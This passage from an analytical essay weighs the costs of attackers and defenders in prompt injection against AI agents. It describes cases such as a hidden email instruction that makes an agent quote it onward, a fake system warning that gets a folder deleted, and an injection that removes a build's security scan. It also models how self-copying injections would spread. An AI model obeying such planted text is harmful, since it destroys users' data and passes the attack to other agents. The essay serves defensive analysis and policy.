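If only the attacker's search gets cheaper, the defender's cost keeps rising. If both sides get the same discount, the defender's cost first rises by half, then falls to little more than half of what it was.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that allowing for diminishing returns doesn't change the basic pattern. Overlap between the two searches helps the defender. If both sides find the easiest flaws first, a defender who finds 60 has found all 20 that the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human searches do. For human searches, they cite Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders. A 2017 RAND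 study supports Rescorla's argument but isn't conclusive.

Applying the model to agents requires deciding what counts as one weakness. If every wording of an attack is a separate weakness, N is practically unlimited and the defender can never find most of them. If training on one version of a technique also protects against the others, N could be as small as the few dozen techniques on Damianakis and Psounis's list. In the training results described earlier, protection carried over to some kinds of new attack but barely to others.

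### The case for defenders

A developer can attack a new model for months before any outsider sees it. Fabian similarly says that in security generally, defenders can use every tool an attacker has, and use it first. But the developer has a deadline, while attackers can keep searching for as long as the product is in use. Customers also connect the model to tools that its developer never tested.

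The developer also sees more than an outside attacker does. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser could send a draft injection to a simulator that showed how the agent would react. But only the model's supplier has this advantage. A company that builds an agent on a hosted model sees no more of the model's internals than an attacker does. The company does know its own systems, but Fabian warns that an attacker's agents can learn an unfamiliar network quickly by reading its documentation.

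A large supplier can also spread its costs over many users. If hardening a model costs $10 million and 100 million people use it, the cost is 10 cents per user. Attackers can spread the cost of finding an attack over the same users, so size alone doesn't favor either side. But the incentives differ, because thieves keep what they steal, while a supplier recovers its security spending only if customers will pay for a safer product.

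The defenders' most distinctive advantage is probably that a vendor can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. In one case, anyone could hijack agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and steal customer data by filling in a form. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), Salesforce had fixed all three flaws involved by August 19, 2026, five weeks before the researchers published them. But customers who stay on an old version of a model miss such fixes, and developers can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A bad update would also reach every customer at once.

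Developers can keep their best attack models private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. A strong search then costs criminals more than it costs OpenAI, and a gap like that helps defenders in the model above. The gap may not last, because the code for Climbing the Hill is public and Fabian expects open-weight models to catch up soon.

### The case for attackers

Attackers can study a finished defense before they choose an attack, which is why Nasr and colleagues called their paper *The Attacker Moves Second*. But the developer of a hosted product can then respond, so speed may matter more than order. Suppose an attacker needs two days to find each attack, and the developer blocks it a day after its first use. The attacker then has a working attack a third of the time. If better software cuts the search to two hours and blocking still takes a day, that share rises to 92%. To benefit from moving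 last, the developer has to automate its response as well as its search for attacks.

A defender has to stop every attack only if a single success does serious harm. OpenAI's guidance on designing agents to resist prompt injection compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. An employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits what the worker can give away. If an agent can refund no more than $50 a day without approval, hijacking it costs the company at most $50 a day in refunds. A longer attack also gives the defender more chances to notice. If each of four steps has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker gets through unnoticed only 41% of the time.

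Attackers can reuse their work when firms share a model. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents, and finding an attack on a model costs $500. If all the firms use the same model, an attacker can reach them all for $500. If they use ten models and each needs its own attack, reaching them all costs $5,000. But one fix to a shared model also protects all 1,000 firms. The firms' agents also have different tools, and an attack that relies on a payment tool fails against an agent without one. Using many models may protect firms less than this example suggests, because the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the IPI Arena often worked on the other models too.

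Many agent owners test very little. Only 34.7% of technical decision-makers in a VentureBeat survey said they had bought and set up dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse, according to TechVerda's *OpenAI Confirms Prompt Injection Is Permanent*. The rest still have the supplier's model training and default safeguards, which may protect them more than a separate filter would.

A small experiment suggests that cheap attackers succeed first against poorly protected accounts. In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, Shankar (2026) had about 100 agents attack his own online accounts for five hours, using open-weight models modified to stop them refusing requests. The agents got into three accounts through flaws in old side projects and two by guessing passwords. They failed to get into his main email account, password manager or bank. This was one person's test of ordinary accounts,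 not of AI agents, but small firms may have many agents as neglected as those side projects.

### More agents and more places to attack them

As a product gains users, more attacks on it earn back their cost, even if neither the attacks nor the agent changes. Agents also tend to gain tools. An agent with five places where outsiders can plant text and four actions that could do harm has 20 possible paths between them, and doubling both numbers gives 80. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this growth helps the attacker. If the defender finds 60 of 100 weaknesses and the attacker finds 20, the attacker is left with eight that the defender missed. If the total grows to 200 and each side finds as many as before, the attacker has 14, and the defender must find 120 to bring that back to eight.

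They compare this to a border wall. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers can go around it. Similarly, a company that filters its agent's email but not its calendar invitations may only change where attackers plant their text.

Small firms can't afford to close all of these gaps themselves. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) studied two common ways that spending might lower the chance of a breach. In both, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss without protection. A firm that expects to lose $1,000 a year from attacks on its agent should therefore spend at most $370, which would buy less than three hours of work from the experts Zhang and colleagues hired. For 10,000 such firms together, the limit is $3.7 million, enough for extensive testing. The model's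 supplier is in the best position to do that testing, and small firms depend on it. They can still limit their own agents' permissions, which costs little.

### Injections that copy themselves

Agents increasingly read what other agents write. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had found injections that make an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into its output, where another agent might read it. OpenAI had discovered these injections in June, while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks.

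CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest example. A user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. Hidden text in the email tells the agent to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole email at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent does both, so its reply contains the hidden text. If the recipient also has an agent, that agent may follow the same instructions.

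Other attacks did more damage. A fake system warning made an agent delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another injection made an agent remove a security scan from a program's build script. The email and file tests targeted a research model based on the small GPT-5.4-mini, but an attack spread over several Slack messages worked on GPT-5.5.

All of this happened in simulation. Cross also points out that OpenAI's examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it on, so they don't establish that such an attack would spread.

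Whether an injection spreads depends on how many new hijacks each hijack causes. Suppose each hijacked agent sends the injection to ten people, 20% of them have an agent that reads their mail, and a quarter of those agents copy it. Each hijack causes 10 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5 more on average, so the chain soon dies out, and each hijack the attacker starts leads to only one more in total. If 80% of people have such an agent and nothing else changes, each hijack causes two more. The number of new hijacks doubles each round and reaches 1,024 in the tenth, while the attacker pays only to plant the first injection.

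Defenders don't have to stop every copy to prevent this. With 80% of people using agents, the chain dies out if training cuts the share of agents that copy the injection from 25% to below 12.5%. Requiring a person's approval for bulk messages also helps. If each hijacked agent can reach only one person instead of ten, each hijack causes an average of 0.2 more. Email providers could also look for text repeated across many messages, as they already do with spam, although this works less well if agents reword it. OpenAI has made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals so that later models are trained on such attacks.

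### What happened in ordinary software

AI has already made it cheaper to attack ordinary software. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, the working attack that uses it. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at building exploits.

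The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of severe flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, so they may have found more flaws because they searched more. Epoch AI doesn't give a cost per flaw, and we can't calculate one from the credits, because $100 million was only the upper limit on what could be spent and the partners found some flaws in other ways.

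Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, and raised four false alarms. The curl maintainers had already used several AI scanners, which may have left little to find. If so, the result could be an early sign of the point where defenders start to gain. But one project is weak evidence, and Mythos would also have found little if it missed the same kinds of flaw as the earlier scanners.

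When exploits become cheaper to develop, bugs that defenders left unfixed can become urgent, as happened with PHP in October 2026. PHP runs about 70% of websites. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem usable in an attack, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. In August 2026, the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a way to take over servers that run PHP. Cross (2026), in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that researchers at Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, said AI models had made this substantially easier.

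The repair took about ten weeks of secret work, changes to about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Whittaker thinks these attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Still, the secrecy mostly held, the largest web hosts received fixes early, and there was no initial wave of mass hacking. Many smaller servers remained unpatched at the end of October.

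Companies that run agents also ignore some weaknesses, such as injections that work too rarely to earn a bounty. Better attack software could make some of these weaknesses reliable to exploit, as it did with the PHP bugs.

The summary *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* presents a more hopeful view from the writer Maxwell Tabarrok. He argues that attack and defense in cybersecurity have both improved enormously without attacks becoming more common relative to computer use, and he thinks the same might be true of AI. But a steady rate of attacks doesn't show that the balance was steady in the sense used here, because defenders may have had to spend much more to keep the rate from rising.

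### Where the comparison fails

Programmers can usually patch a software flaw so that the exploit no longer works on patched servers, but training an agent against an injection usually lowers the attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", as VentureBeat reported. Seven months later, after GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, Wallace and colleagues still called robustness "far from solved".

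Partial fixes limit what the defender can achieve by searching. Suppose each fix in the earlier example removes only 90% of a weakness, leaving it a tenth as useful to the attacker. If the defender finds and fixes all 100 weaknesses, an attacker who also finds all 100 still has the equivalent of ten unfixed ones. More searching can't reduce that to eight, so the defender would have to limit the damage in some other way, such as restricting what the agent may do.

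Partial fixes can still be enough against thieves, because an attack becomes unprofitable when too few attempts succeed. They are less reassuring when a single success would be very valuable to the attacker.

Agents also have some advantages over ordinary software. A supplier can replace a hosted model in one place, whereas millions of separate owners have to patch PHP. Attackers can also use a public patch to locate the flaw, and Arghire writes that mass activity against PHP servers began shortly after the patches came out. They learn much less from an update to a hosted model, since outsiders can't compare the old parameters with the new ones.

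### Policies that could help defenders

Limiting access to the strongest attack tools gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers get the same tools. In the first table, the defender's bill peaks at $30,000, when the cost of finding a flaw falls to $500 for both sides. The defender would avoid that peak if it got the $250 price while attackers still paid $1,000. It could then spend its usual $20,000 and find 80 flaws, leaving the attacker with two usable ones. Once attackers got the $250 price too, they would have eight, the same as at the start.

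Anthropic tried to provide such a head start through Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos only to a few major technology companies, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains. OpenAI has planned a similar system in which only known partners can use its latest models for security work, according to ITPro. These programs help most if the people who maintain widely used systems can take part and have the staff to fix what they find. However, Whittaker reports that bug reports to the PHP project are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. Access limits also stop helping once an equally strong open-weight model is available.

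Companies could also share attack data. Because attacks are cheap to reuse in training, five suppliers that pool their collections could each get five times as many for the same money. But a shared collection could leak, and each supplier would prefer to let the others search for attacks. OpenAI waited three months to publish its discovery of self-copying injections, so it alerted neither attackers nor other developers during that time. As a compromise, a supplier could run its secret attacks against other companies' agents and report only the results and techniques. Developers would then learn what to fix without the supplier handing out thousands of working attacks.

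Liability rules could require the companies best able to prevent an attack to pay for the damage. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares fraud at cash machines in different countries. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer usually bore the loss. American banks spent less on security than British banks but suffered less fraud, because liability gave them a reason to spend the money well.

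An agent's supplier controls how vulnerable the model is to injections, and the deployer controls what a hijacked agent can do. Dividing the losses the same way would make sense but would be hard in practice. Injections work only some of the time, so a court would struggle to decide whether a model was unreasonably vulnerable. Suppliers might also respond to liability by making their agents refuse useful tasks. The cash machine example supports the general principle, but it doesn't settle how to divide losses between two companies.

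Governments or large customers could instead require testing before release, which cheaper attack software makes more affordable. At the $0.05 per run assumed earlier, 200 attempts on each of 100 scenarios would cost $1,000. Writing the scenarios costs far more, about $400,000 at the $4,000 each assumed for the IPI Arena, so it would be wasteful for every small deployer to write its own. A requirement on suppliers would spread that cost over all their customers.

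If such a rule allowed testing against a fixed list of attacks, suppliers could train on the list and pass without making their agents much safer. A useful rule would require tests with adaptive attacks, keep some scenarios secret, and make suppliers publish the attack success rate for several numbers of attempts. It would also require new tests after major updates, because a fix for one kind of injection can make an agent more vulnerable to another.
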